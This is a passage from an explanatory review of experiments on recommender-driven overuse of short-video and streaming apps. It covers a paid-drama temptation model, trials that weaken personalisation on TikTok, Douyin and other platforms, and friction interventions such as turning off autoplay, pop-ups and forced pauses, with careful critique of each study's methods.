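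The result for long videos depends heavily on assuming that the viewer decides once per video and then watches all of it. This is reasonable for an episode she has paid for. But on YouTube she could start a 12-minute video intending to leave after two. She would then face a new decision every minute, and the long video would keep her watching just as twelve short ones would. The model therefore seems better suited to token packs, which commit people's money, than to free videos they can close at any time.

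Bao also compared 353 dramas on the platform. After adjusting for differences such as language, genre and the number of episodes, the completion rate was about 2.4 percentage points lower for each extra minute of episode length. The average rate was 11.4%. This fits the model, but a simpler explanation is that, for the same number of episodes, a series with longer episodes takes longer to finish, so fewer people would probably finish it even if temptation played no part.

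### Simulated limits and breaks

To simulate changes to the app, Bao built a larger model that also includes habit formation and gradual learning about the show's quality. The table gives the average gain or loss per viewer, including those who never pay. This figure includes enjoyment and habit but not temptation, which Bao treats as a mistake.

| Change to the app | Average gain or loss per viewer | Profit per viewer |
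|---|---|---|
| None | −$0.25 | $5.32 |
| Remove the $4.99 pack | $0.21 | $4.01 |
| Remove the $4.99 and $9.99 packs | $0.32 | $3.64 |
| Default limit, 10 cents to opt out | −$0.16 | $4.54 |
| Default limit, 50 cents to opt out | $0.06 | $3.87 |
| One-minute break when buying tokens | −$0.20 | $5.09 |
| Five-minute break when buying tokens | −$0.07 | $4.61 |

Removing the smallest pack helps mainly because fewer people start paying. The share of viewers who buy tokens falls from 23% to 14%, while the share who finish the series stays at 10%.

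The default limit allows only one purchase unless the viewer opts out before she starts watching. It works because she underestimates how much she will watch. If she expects to stop after eight episodes, she sees no point in spending 50 cents to remove a limit she doesn't think she will reach, so the limit is still in place to stop her when she does. Someone who wants to see the whole series can buy the largest pack and never notice the limit.

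The break works because a viewer who has to wait five minutes for the next episode is less tempted by it than one who can watch it immediately.

Bao estimated in September 2025 that lengthening episodes from one minute to seven would reduce the average loss from temptation from 53 cents to 44 cents, a modest effect for such a fundamental change to the product.

Every change in the table that helps viewers also reduces profit, so a platform has little reason to adopt any of them voluntarily. But these are predictions from a model, and Bao calls for an experiment to check them.

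Bao also applied the estimates to TikTok, in what the 2026 version calls a "fun exercise". The exercise suggests that temptation costs American users $10.2 billion a month and that a default time limit could recover $6.8 billion of this. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20.3 billion a year for all social media in the United States. Over a year, Bao's figure for TikTok alone is about six times as high. Some of the difference may be real, but Bao assumes that TikTok tempts people as strongly as a paid drama does. Neither total is reliable enough to use as an estimate of the harm.

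### How long does temptation last?

Bao cannot observe how long temptation lasts and infers it from the packs people choose. Someone tempted for eight minutes will tend to buy the smallest pack, while someone tempted for half an hour will buy a larger one. The estimated average rose from 4.7 minutes in the April 2025 version of the study to 6.6 in the September version. It is 11.2 minutes in the abstract of the newest version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems*.

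The gap between planned and actual viewing was 82% in all three versions, because it comes almost directly from the purchase records. Results that depend on the model changed more between versions. The average viewer gained an estimated 21 cents from the series in the September 2025 version but lost an estimated 25 cents in the May 2026 version.

How long temptation lasts also affects which remedies would work. If the restorer's temptation lasted 11 minutes instead of two, the 12-minute video would look worth −12 + 33 = +21, and she would start it. A two-minute wait, like the shortest in Phone Dashboard, would leave most of an 11-minute temptation in place. But averages can mislead, because a few people with very long temptations raise them. The September 2025 estimates imply that temptation lasted less than about three and a half minutes for half of viewers and more than 17 minutes for a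 tenth. A short wait could help the half with the briefest temptations a good deal but do little for the tenth with the longest.

### Curious viewers and naive ones

A viewer may sensibly buy a small pack because she doesn't know whether a show is any good. If she enjoys the first eight episodes, she can buy eight more. She pays more per episode this way, but she avoids spending $29.99 on a show she might have abandoned.

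Bao tested this by calculating what would have happened if everyone who bought a $4.99 pack at a certain stage had bought the $9.99 pack instead. People who soon stopped watching would have wasted money, and people who kept going would have saved some. If small packs were a sensible precaution, the switch should cost viewers money on average.

| Stage of the series | Viewers | Average saving from the larger pack |
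|---|---|---|
| Episodes 10–20 | 797 | −$1.72 |
| Episodes 20–30 | 203 | −$0.72 |
| Episodes 30–40 | 140 | −$0.84 |
| Episodes 40–50 | 97 | $0.20 |
| Episodes 50–60 | 74 | $0.30 |
| Episodes 60–70 | 83 | $2.62 |
| Episodes 70–80 | 154 | −$3.28 |

Up to episode 40, small packs were cheaper on average, so curiosity could explain many of those purchases. Between episodes 40 and 70, the larger pack would have saved money. People who have seen 60 episodes know what the show is like, so curiosity is a poor explanation for their choices. Near the end, the larger pack would have lost money because few episodes remained to use it on.

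Bao argues that the negative figures don't count against self-control problems, because the test gives only a lower bound on overspending. That is correct, but it means the evidence hardest to explain by learning comes from about 250 cases, and in most of them the saving was 30 cents or less. Bao also has evidence that viewers decide quickly, since about 99% of them continued to the next episode from the third free one onwards. A shortage of cash is also unlikely to explain why viewers bought small packs, since more than half of viewers did all their watching in one sitting.

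Bao also assumes that viewers are naive, meaning that they don't expect to be tempted again once the present temptation passes. This is hard to reconcile with Allcott and colleagues' finding that people forecast their use to within about 4%. Both may be right if people learn to predict familiar temptations but still misjudge new ones. Allcott and colleagues' participants were predicting their use of apps they opened every day, just after a reminder of how much they had used them, while Bao's viewers were new to the show.

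If some of Bao's viewers did know their weakness, the same purchases imply stronger temptation among the others. Bao estimates that if a fifth of viewers were fully aware, temptation would have to be 11% stronger and last 55% longer. Assuming naivety is therefore cautious when estimating temptation, but less cautious when judging policies. Someone who knows her weakness might buy a small pack on purpose so that she has to stop and pay again, and removing the pack would take away that stopping point. She might also pay to avoid a default limit if she expected to want more later.

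Paid drama is an imperfect substitute for a free feed. Its writers fill it with plot twists, and each episode makes the next one more interesting. A viewer who planned to watch eight episodes may become absorbed in the story, change her mind and be glad she did. The purchase records show that her plan changed, but Bao has no data on whether she regretted it. Videos in a feed rarely continue one another's stories, so the pull to see the next one may be weaker. But viewers never have to pay to continue a feed, which has no final episode.

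### Overuse without a recommender

Both studies support the overuse claim, but neither isolates the effect of a recommender. Allcott and colleagues changed the cost of using apps and people's ability to limit their use, but the feeds stayed the same in every group. Their study therefore can't show whether a cruder feed would have reduced the excess, or by how much. Their 48 minutes of excess use also include time in web browsers, which people use for much besides feeds.

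Everyone in Bao's sample watched the same episodes in the same order, with no recommender choosing the next one. Paying viewers still watched for 23 minutes longer than their first purchases implied, so people can go well past their plans without software picking items to suit them.

Researchers could estimate how much a recommender adds to unplanned use by combining the Limit with a change to the feed. They would randomly assign people to a personalised feed or one ordered by popularity, then let half of each group set limits. If the personalised feed only offered better videos, people might spend more time on it without wanting to restrict themselves more. If it worsened their self-control, access to limits should reduce use by more minutes in the personalised group.

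## Experiments that weaken or improve the personalised feed

Several groups have run simpler experiments that change the feed but don't offer anyone a time limit. Some replaced a personalised feed with a cruder one, and others compared a recommender with an improved version. These experiments provide strong evidence for the usage claim but weaker evidence on overuse, since people may leave a feed sooner just because it is worse.

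### Feeds without the prediction

During the 2020 American election campaign, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. This substantially reduced the time they spent on the platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary by IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. Part of the drop may have come from a restored stopping cue rather than the loss of personalised prediction, because a chronological feed eventually reaches posts the user has already seen.

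Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, describes a cleaner test on an Indian app that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. The app replaced the personalised feed with random posts for a randomly chosen 1% of users, about two million people, while another six million kept the usual feed. Over a month, the random feed reduced time in the app by 35% and posts viewed by 14%, from 247 to 212.

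Time fell by more than the number of posts, so people spent about a quarter less time on each post on average (0.65/0.86 ≈ 0.76). This is consistent with people skipping through posts that bored them.

The users had consented through the app's terms of service rather than volunteering for a study, so they are unlikely to have used the app less to please a researcher. This makes the experiment unusually good evidence that personalisation increases use. The size of the drop is less informative about other apps, because random posts are a worse replacement than the popular posts a platform would probably show instead.

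Kalra concludes that users value personalisation. That follows if people's viewing shows what they want, but someone who had trouble stopping would also watch less when the posts got worse.

Some of the lost time also went to other apps. Kalra mainly studied hostile posts about India's Muslim minority. The users who had previously seen the most of these posts cut their viewing by 23%, and in a survey of more than 8,000 participants, they reported spending more time on other platforms. If they moved to another personalised feed, the 35% drop overstates how much time they got back.

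Changing a feed's ranking does not necessarily reduce use. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned participants to the platforms' own rankings or to one of five alternatives, without telling them which they had. Some alternatives favoured posts likely to appeal across political divides, and another added news from credible outlets.

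Across the five alternatives, active use fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. Participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being did not measurably change. These effects are tiny, partly because the extension worked only on the 30 to 50 posts that each platform's own predictions had already selected, and didn't affect the mobile apps, where people could scroll as before.

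### Better recommendations on Netflix and in a student experiment

Netflix periodically stops updating the recommender for a small share of its subscribers to measure the effect of recent improvements. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, which covered 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the old recommender, while the treatment group received each update as Netflix released it.

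The updates increased hours viewed by 0.37% and the number of days on which people played something by 0.21%. So people watched about 0.16% more on each day they used Netflix, and more than half of the extra viewing came from additional days. In the tests by Ding and colleagues at Meta, nearly all the extra watching seemed to come from longer visits. Netflix's updates may have had more effect on whether people found something to watch than on when they stopped.

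The 0.21% gain is small, but it came from two months of routine engineering. Aridor and colleagues cite a model-based estimate that going back to the main method of ten years ago would reduce days with a play by 4%. The gain is about a twentieth the size of that reduction.

Subscribers also finished 1.3% more titles, where finishing meant watching at least 15 minutes on the first day, or the whole title if it was shorter. The results were the same with thresholds of 30 and 45 minutes. Subscribers gave 0.57% more positive ratings, but positive ratings made up a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. Aridor and colleagues, who all worked at Netflix, suggest that better recommendations led people to try a few extra titles that suited them less well. This is plausible, since people generally prefer the first titles they play to later ones. Ratings of single titles, like surveys about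 single videos, can miss regret about the whole evening.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *WATCHLENS*, ran a much smaller experiment that varied only the recommendations for the next video. They built an app with 1,000 popular short videos in five categories, and 30 university students used it for at least 20 minutes a day over four days. The home feed stayed the same. For two days, the videos recommended beside the one playing came from its category, and for the other two they came from all five. One group of students started with same-category recommendations and the other with mixed ones, so that tiredness or boredom late in the experiment would not favour either version.

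| Median across students | Varied next videos | Similar next videos |
|---|---|---|
| Time on each video | 34.0 seconds | 44.8 seconds |
| Watch time per session | 700 seconds | 1,079 seconds |
| Videos per session | 23 | 25 |

Recommending similar rather than varied videos raised watch time per session by 54%, mostly because the students stayed longer on each video. The number of videos per session rose by only 9%. After a video, students left the app 2.5% of the time with similar recommendations and 3.0% of the time with varied ones, which Kim and Lee regard as comparable. If every exit had followed a video, that difference would lengthen sessions by a fifth, but students could also leave from the home feed, and 30 people are too few to measure such a small difference reliably.

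The daily minimum makes the 54% hard to interpret. A typical session lasted 18 minutes with similar videos, so a student could nearly meet the requirement in one sitting, but under 12 minutes with varied videos, so the student would have to come back. Students might have watched for the same total time each day under both versions, but Kim and Lee report watch time only per session. Students also had to click on each next video, because Kim and Lee had removed automatic swiping to make the students' choices visible. Similarity might matter more or less in an app where the next video is one swipe away.

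### Two reasons to leave sooner

The model of Kleinberg and colleagues helps separate two possible explanations for a drop in use. In the model, a session has a part the user wants and a part in which impulse keeps her there. Suppose each minute the bicycle restorer wants has a net value of 2 to her, and each minute after that has a net value of −1.

| Feed | Minutes she wants | Minutes past that | Total | Net value |
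|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 10 | 5 | 15 | 20 − 5 = 15 |
| Worse match | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Less temptation | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 − 0 = 20 |

Both changes cut her use by a third. With the worse match, she watches less because she runs out of bicycle videos she cares about, and she still spends as many unwanted minutes as before. The other feed keeps those videos but drops the crash clips she can't resist, which leaves her better off than she was at the start. Switching off personalisation probably has some of both effects.

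Some evidence suggests that removing tempting posts can reduce use. McCrosky, Stalinski and their co-authors (2025) randomly hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, which reduced the time they spent on the platforms. In a separate survey experiment, they found evidence that toxic posts arouse curiosity and that people don't always benefit from what engages them. A personalised feed can learn which users respond to such posts and show those users more of them. Some of the heavy users in Kalra's experiment may therefore have lost posts that tempted them, and others posts they enjoyed.

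Regret is probably the most useful outcome for separating the two explanations. The restorer would regret half of her ten minutes with the worse match and none of them with the less tempting feed. A fall in enjoyment also suggests that the match got worse, but people can enjoy a video that they later regret watching.

Researchers can also restore a user's original personalised feed after weakening it, then measure how long her sessions last. If her sessions had been longer only because the feed matched her interests, they should return to 15 minutes immediately. If the weaker feed broke a habit or taught her something about herself, part of the reduction should last.

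### TikTok with less personalisation

European law requires TikTok to offer users a feed without personalisation. With this option, TikTok shows them popular videos from where they live and around the world, according to the news site techyes.

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025), a preregistered experiment by Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter, followed 88 TikTok users for two weeks. They used the normal feed in the first week and a less personalised one in the second. They answered a survey each day and sent screenshots of their recorded use. In the second week, they opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They also enjoyed it less but reported better self-regulation. The abstract gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

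The fall in enjoyment suggests that the feed matched participants' tastes less well. The rise in self-regulation is better evidence of a self-control problem than a drop in minutes would be, because people who had always stopped when they wanted to would have had little room to improve. But it doesn't show that participants became better at resisting temptation. A less enjoyable feed is easier to leave, which may have made them feel more disciplined.

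A person who just wants to get to bed on time may not care whether her self-control has improved or her phone has become boring. She still has to decide whether the extra sleep is worth the lost enjoyment.

Everyone had the normal feed first, which is a serious weakness because anything else that changed between the weeks could have contributed to the result. Daily questions and screenshots could make people more aware of their use, and this awareness might build up over a fortnight even if the feed stayed the same. Kim and Lee avoided this problem by varying the order, but that has a drawback in a study of habits, because a week with a duller feed could affect use in the normal week that followed.

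Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025), in *What TikTok Personalization Reveals About Human-AI Interaction*, studied 612 people in the European Union for two weeks. Some switched off personalisation while a control group used TikTok as normal, and everyone answered questions before and after. Switching it off significantly reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health or political polarisation. It also made participants feel that TikTok adapted to them less. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects.

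Questionnaires on problematic use generally ask about loss of control, so the result supports the overuse claim more directly than a drop in minutes would. But people who use an app less for any reason may also report fewer problems with it.

Some people may also have dropped out. An earlier conference abstract, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (SIPS, 2025), described an experiment with 700 users. If the missing participants were mostly people who strongly disliked the new feed, those who stayed would have been unusually happy with it.

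The lack of an effect on mental health isn't surprising after two weeks, and Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being over a much longer period. Masciantonio and Gugushvili surveyed 500 Americans and found that those who thought TikTok responded well to their preferences tended to feel better. This was only a correlation, and people in a good mood may rate the app more favourably.

### What participants think the researchers want

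In both TikTok experiments, participants could tell that their feed had changed. Someone who has just switched to a less personalised feed and is then asked whether she feels in control can probably guess which answer the researchers hope for. Psychologists call the resulting bias a demand effect. It is most likely to distort questionnaire answers, but people can also use an app less because they think the researchers want them to.

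Kalra's result makes it unlikely that demand effects explain all of the drop in use, because use also fell among people who hadn't volunteered. But it isn't evidence against demand effects on self-regulation, which researchers can only measure by asking people. A platform could reduce this problem by changing the feed for one group unannounced, then sending both groups the same general survey. Many people would notice that their videos had got worse, but they would have less reason to connect this with questions about self-control.

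Tracking only one app is another limitation. If the restorer replaces half an hour of TikTok with half an hour of Instagram, she may truthfully report more control over TikTok and still go to bed late. Researchers therefore need to record use of the whole phone, including apps without feeds.

### After the old feed returns

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Economists paid some participants to go without personalisation for four weeks and others to give up Douyin completely, while a control group carried on as usual. After the four weeks, the group that had gone without personalisation got their old feed back but used Douyin significantly less than the control group. Use in the group that had given up Douyin did not change significantly.

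This pattern is surprising if habit explains it. In Allcott and colleagues' model, giving up an app completely should weaken the habit more than using a duller version of the app, so those who abstained should have shown the larger lasting drop.

Out-of-date recommendations are another possible explanation, but they are unlikely to be the whole one. Participants turned off personalisation by logging out, so Douyin had no fresh data on their accounts for four weeks, and their old feed may have been worse when they returned to it. But Douyin had no fresh data on those who abstained either, and they went back to roughly their old level of use.

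People may have learned something from the duller feed that they didn't learn from abstinence. The group without personalisation reported working or studying more efficiently and came to view Douyin more negatively. They may have realised how little they got from the app. Or the urge to open it may have faded after they repeatedly opened it out of habit and found nothing good. The bad videos may also have just put them off, in which case the effect would have worn off once they noticed the videos had improved.

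The experiment is too small to show which of these explanations is right. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), a registry entry for a trial with the same design, lists about 75 people per group. The entry dates from July 2022, about a month after the four weeks ended, so it does little to rule out selective reporting. A significant change in one group but not the other also doesn't establish that the groups differed, because with so few people, abstinence could have had a similar effect that the researchers failed to detect.

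Logging out may also have removed more than the recommendations. It probably made it harder to follow favourite accounts or exchange videos with friends, and the people affected may have found other ways to keep in touch.

The economists planned a larger trial for December 2024 to February 2025, with 250 people in each of the same three groups. The registry entry, *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025), includes no results. The analysis plan, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* (Gao, Gao and colleagues), addresses several weaknesses of the first experiment. Participants in the group without personalisation earn 10 yuan for each week they stay logged out, however much they watch as guests, so the payment doesn't reward lower use. Software checks eight times a day whether they have logged in.

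Weekly screenshots cover every app used for more than ten minutes, which should show whether people move to other short-video apps. The researchers follow everyone for four weeks after the treatment. They also ask participants whether Douyin's recommendations got worse after the first month and what they think the study is about. Comparing people who guessed the aim with those who didn't would be a useful but only partial check on demand effects, because people who guess correctly may also respond differently to the feed.

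Dekker's doctoral thesis, *(Dis)engagement by design* (2026), adds that personalisation does a lot to sustain existing habits but seems to matter less while a habit is forming. If so, switching off personalisation could help long-standing users more than new ones. The chapter on how habits form is under embargo until May 2028.

### Does a personalised feed make people less patient?

The studies so far are mostly about whether personalised feeds exploit limited self-control. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) make the stronger claim that personalisation makes people less patient. In laboratory experiments at two Chinese universities, they asked a randomly chosen half of about 300 students to turn off recommendations in their short-video apps. All the students browsed for the same length of time and then answered questions that measured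 their patience. The researchers also ran four-week field experiments with about 200 students.

Turning off recommendations made men more patient, but no effect appeared in women. Gong and colleagues attribute this difference to men's preference for highly stimulating videos.

The laboratory design avoids part of the ambiguity about duller feeds because everyone watched for the same length of time, so the result can't come from some students leaving sooner. There is also no obvious reason why a worse match should make someone more willing to wait for a reward, although boredom might change people's answers in ways that are hard to predict.

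The evidence is thin. The registry entry gives no figures, and Gong and colleagues filed it almost two years after the research ended. Apparent differences between men and women are often due to chance, especially in small samples. If half of the laboratory participants were men, the comparison among men had only about 75 in each group. Even if the effect is real, patience measured in a survey may have little to do with whether someone can put down a phone late at night.

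### Letting people choose between the feeds

None of these experiments reports regret as a main result. Researchers could also test whether people are better off with the duller feed by letting them try both and then choose freely. Someone who keeps personalisation off without being paid to presumably thinks the extra control is worth the worse videos.

*How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* (Gao, Lyu and Meng, 2025) is a registered trial of this kind with 1,200 planned participants. The researchers tell some Douyin users that switching off personalisation can reduce overuse, tell others that it can broaden their sources of information, and give a control group unrelated text. A week later, the first two groups receive each other's message. The researchers use screenshots to check who has changed the setting, and they run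 a final survey four weeks after the main experiment.

The researchers expect some people to switch personalisation off and later turn it back on, and they plan to ask why. A user might have tried the alternative and sensibly preferred the better videos. Or she might have underestimated how much the duller feed would bother her, or given in to a moment's temptation. The timing of her switches could help distinguish these cases. If she turns personalisation off every morning and back on at eleven every night, a self-control problem explains this much better than a considered preference for either feed.

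## Experiments that put stopping points back

Researchers can also keep the recommender and change the interface, for example by switching off autoplay or pausing the feed. The recommendations stay as good as before, so people who leave sooner aren't leaving because the videos got worse. But they may be leaving because the interruption annoys them, which most of these experiments can't rule out.

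### Netflix without autoplay

When an episode ends, Netflix starts the next one after a five-second countdown. With autoplay off, the next episode plays only if the viewer presses a "Next Episode" button. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, Schaffner, Chetty and colleagues (2024) tested the difference on 76 Americans who watched Netflix at least three times a week. The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to turn autoplay off for 10 to 17 days and used a browser extension to check that they did. Participants then requested their viewing records from Netflix and gave the researchers logs for the study and the six months before it.

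| | Average before the study | Effect of turning autoplay off |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing per day | About 50 minutes | −21.0 minutes |
| Session length | 55.9 minutes | −17.6 minutes |
| Gap between videos in a session | About 1 minute | +24.4 seconds |
| Time between sessions | About 18 hours | No significant change |

The 21 minutes are easy to misread because both groups watched more per day during the study than before it, and viewing rose by less in the group without autoplay. The researchers think viewing rose because taking part reminded people of Netflix. The result for session length is clearer, because sessions stayed about the same length in the control group and became shorter in the group without autoplay.

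The estimates are less certain than the method suggests because the comparison periods overlap. To judge what could happen by chance, the researchers compared the 11-day study period with 164 earlier periods of the same length. Most of these share 10 days with the next, and the six months they cover contain only about 16 separate 11-day periods.

Some of the lost viewing may also have been video that nobody was watching. Participants said they used Netflix as background noise or to fall asleep, and the logs count episodes as viewing even when autoplay plays them after someone has fallen asleep.

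The recommender had little to do with the result, because series made up 86% of viewing time and the next item was usually the next episode. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that a stopping cue can shorten sessions, whatever software picks the items.

The study is weaker evidence of overuse. Before it, 95% of participants said they felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. Afterwards, about half of those who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, and about a third planned to keep it off. One of those who wanted it back didn't want to leave a comfortable bed to find the remote. One participant said having to press the button made it obvious that this was the third episode. In a University of Chicago news article, Schaffner said five seconds is hardly enough time for viewers to revisit their original intentions. That may be true of the third who planned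 to keep autoplay off, but people who want it back after trying the alternative may just like it.

### Click-to-play and "load more" on TikTok

Short videos end every few seconds, so a feed can restore stopping points after each video or after a batch of them. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, tried both on 20 people aged 21 to 28, who used their own TikTok accounts on a tablet in a laboratory. With click-to-play, each video stayed paused until the user started it. With "load more", the feed stopped after a fixed number of videos until the user chose to continue. Everyone tried all four combinations of the two features, in varying order. A researcher interrupted each session after 4 to 12 minutes, and participants then filled in a questionnaire on their sense of agency and guessed how long they had been scrolling.

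| Version of TikTok | Sense of agency | Average overestimate of time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.56 | 271 seconds |
| "Load more" | 4.75 | 277 seconds |
| Click-to-play | 5.25 | 200 seconds |
| Both | 5.20 | 187 seconds |

Click-to-play clearly raised the sense of agency. "Load more" may have had no effect, since the difference was not statistically significant (p = .222), and adding it to click-to-play didn't raise the sense of agency further.

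Participants nevertheless preferred "load more". One said that people open TikTok to let themselves "be carried along" and that having to tap to start every video would be frustrating. Reaching the end of a page occasionally, by contrast, made this participant a little more aware of the time spent.

The experiment can't show whether either change helps people stop, because the researcher decided when each session ended. Click-to-play also gives people more to do, and starting every video by hand may make them feel more in control without making them any better at stopping. Monge Roffarello and De Luca caution that the results may be due to how much friction each change added rather than to anything specific to autoplay or infinite scroll.

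### Do people lose track of time?

Participants overestimated how long they had been scrolling in all four versions, whereas one would expect underestimates if feeds make people lose track of time. If the ordinary sessions averaged eight minutes, they felt like twelve and a half. Someone who misjudged time this way while trying to keep to a limit would stop too early.

Other experiments had different results. Jiang, Yan and Yang (2025), in *Losing Track of Time on TikTok?*, had 56 Chinese students watch short videos and read articles for equal lengths of time, either about five minutes or about sixteen. The students estimated the time no less accurately for the videos than for the articles, although a sample of this size could miss a small difference. In a larger test, described in Orange's *I lost track of time*, more than 5,000 volunteers tried to use various apps for a set length of time.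 They tended to overshoot on TikTok and Instagram, underestimating how much time had passed, but came closer on Facebook, the app they knew best.

The timing of the question may explain part of the conflict. Orange's volunteers knew that they had to keep track of time, and absorbing videos leave less attention for doing so. Jiang and colleagues surprised their students with the question after both tasks, so the students had to judge from memory, where an interval full of changes tends to seem longer. Dozens of unrelated videos might therefore make time pass unnoticed during a session but make the session seem long afterwards. Monge Roffarello and De Luca's participants probably relied partly on tracking time and partly on memory, since they could expect the question after the first session.

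On Instagram, Orange's volunteers often stopped at the end of a Story, a clip that then lasted at most 15 seconds, even though they were trying to stop at a target time.

People can also scroll for longer than they intended without misjudging the time. In interviews for *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of regretted sessions, some participants realised only afterwards how long they had scrolled. Others knew at the time that they were scrolling for longer than they had meant to and carried on, one of them despite a deadline. An on-screen clock could help the first group but would give the second no new information.

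### A pop-up against gradual friction

An interruption that becomes steadily more annoying might reach both groups without startling anyone. Meinhardt, Dragic and colleagues (2026), in *Can't Stop*, tested this idea for seven days on the phones of 104 Android users in Britain and the United States. Their software waited until someone had scrolled through short videos on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook or YouTube for 15 minutes without a break. It then chose one of three interventions at random:

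- a pop-up suggesting a break, which the user could dismiss with one tap
- semi-transparent black spots that gradually covered the screen
- vibrations that grew stronger and more frequent

The spots and vibrations took three and a half minutes to reach full strength. The median time to stop scrolling was 7 seconds with the pop-up, 28 with the vibrations and 56 with the spots. At any given moment, people shown the spots were about 29% less likely to stop than people shown the pop-up. The difference between the pop-up and the vibrations was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

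The pop-up's ratings advantage was brief. Its ratings were highest among people who stopped about 15 seconds after it appeared and noticeably lower among those who took a minute. Ratings of the vibrations fell after a similar time, while ratings of the spots stayed high for almost three minutes. These drops occurred within single encounters, so they don't show that people got used to the pop-up over the week. Only people who had stopped gave ratings, and those who stopped late may have disliked being interrupted from the start.

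A median of seven seconds, after at least 15 minutes of scrolling, looks like evidence that many people were ready to stop and needed only a prompt, because a pause that takes one tap to dismiss should barely affect someone who is following a plan. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Bao's model explains it less well, because a temptation that lasts several minutes would not pass in seven seconds.

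Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Nobody scrolled past 15 minutes without an intervention, so we don't know how many would have stopped anyway. Participants also earned 50 pence for each questionnaire they completed, and the questionnaire appeared only when they stopped after an intervention. This gave them a small financial reason to stop, and the pop-up was the clearest sign that the money was available.

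The median break before the next recorded session was 3.4 hours, but the software recorded only sessions that reached 15 minutes. A person could have gone back for ten minutes at a time all evening without those visits appearing in the data, so the median break may not reflect a real change of activity.

### Who responded to the pop-up

People who scored low on a self-control questionnaire stopped faster with the pop-up than with the vibrations. For people who scored high, the two worked about equally well. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that people who struggle to regulate themselves need an explicit signal, and that subtle friction may not work for those who need help most.

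Their results for impulsivity make this harder to accept. The pop-up's advantage in speed over the vibrations was greatest among the least impulsive participants. Yet impulsive people tended to have low self-control (the correlation was −0.72), so they should have responded as people with low self-control did. The two traits overlap so much that a statistical model may have trouble separating their effects. Impulsive people did rate the pop-up well above the spots, but this difference weakened when the researchers included participants who hadn't experienced all three interventions, while the result for self-control remained.

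Which intervention worked best depended little on where people were or what they were doing. A firm could therefore offer everyone the pop-up, without sensors or a personality test, and let those who find it useless turn it off.

### A face in the black screen

Unlike the pop-up, which let users decide immediately, a forced pause makes everyone wait. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an app that showed YouTube Shorts from each participant's personalised feed and covered the screen for five seconds after every twentieth video. The 84 participants could watch for as long as they liked, up to 30 minutes. Depending on the participant's group, the covered screen showed a live picture from the front camera, a selfie taken earlier, the participant's name or nothing.

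| What appeared for five seconds | Average number of videos watched |
|---|---|
| Selfie | 53.6 |
| Black screen | 56.6 |
| Live camera | 61.3 |
| Name | 94.4 |

The researchers expected the pictures to make people aware of themselves and included the black screen as a control. The black screen worked as well as the pictures, and participants liked it best. In interviews, participants said they had seen their faces reflected in the dark glass. Several used the Korean word *hyunta*, which means a sudden return to reality, and one realised that 20 or 30 minutes had gone by.

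The questionnaires don't support this explanation. Scores for self-awareness were about the same in all four groups, including the one that saw only names. All the pauses were equally long, so the delay alone can't explain why the name group watched so many more videos. Perhaps the name looked like an advert, as one participant said, and people waited for it to finish. Because every group had pauses, the experiment can't show whether any of them reduced viewing compared with an ordinary feed.

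Douyin introduced forced pauses on a much larger scale in 2021. According to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok’s China sibling Douyin launches mandatory five-second pauses in video feed*, the app began to interrupt long sessions with one of six short videos, made with the band Phoenix Legend, that told people to put down the phone or go to bed. Users couldn't swipe these videos away, unlike the celebrity sleep reminders that raised night use on another Chinese platform. One user complained that they thought their phone had broken. Douyin had more than 600 million daily users, so it could have measured the effect very precisely by introducing the pauses for some people later than for others, but the newspaper's report includes no measurements of it.

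### Friction that made people slower

Ruiz, Molina León and Heuer (2024) went further in *Design Frictions on Social Media* and interrupted people at every post. Thirty students each browsed the same 30 posts in an invented app. Half scrolled freely, while the other half had to choose one of four reactions or press "not interested" before they could see the next post.

The students who had to react were much better at telling posts they had seen from new ones. They also took 8.67 minutes to get through the feed, while the others took 3.33, or about 17 seconds a post instead of 7. The extra time could explain the better memory without any change in how mindfully people scrolled. Just over half found the requirement frustrating, and only three of the 15 wanted more apps to have it.

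Everyone went through all 30 posts, so the experiment didn't measure when people would have stopped. It does show that friction can increase the time people spend on a feed as well as reduce it. If the bicycle restorer tends to look at about 30 posts before bed, a feed that slows her down on each one will keep her up later.

### Hiding adverts on Facebook

Adverts already interrupt feeds, so removing them indirectly tests whether interruptions prompt people to leave. If they do, people should stay longer on a feed without adverts. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to hide 82% of adverts from 413 Facebook users for six weeks, with 414 others as a control group. Adverts had made up about one in eight of the items people saw.

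Time on Facebook rose by only about 6%, or 0.65 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The rise was significant in analyses that gave less weight to extreme values. The effect was still small after 19 weeks. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also cite a nine-year experiment at Facebook in which the response to the number of adverts was similarly weak.

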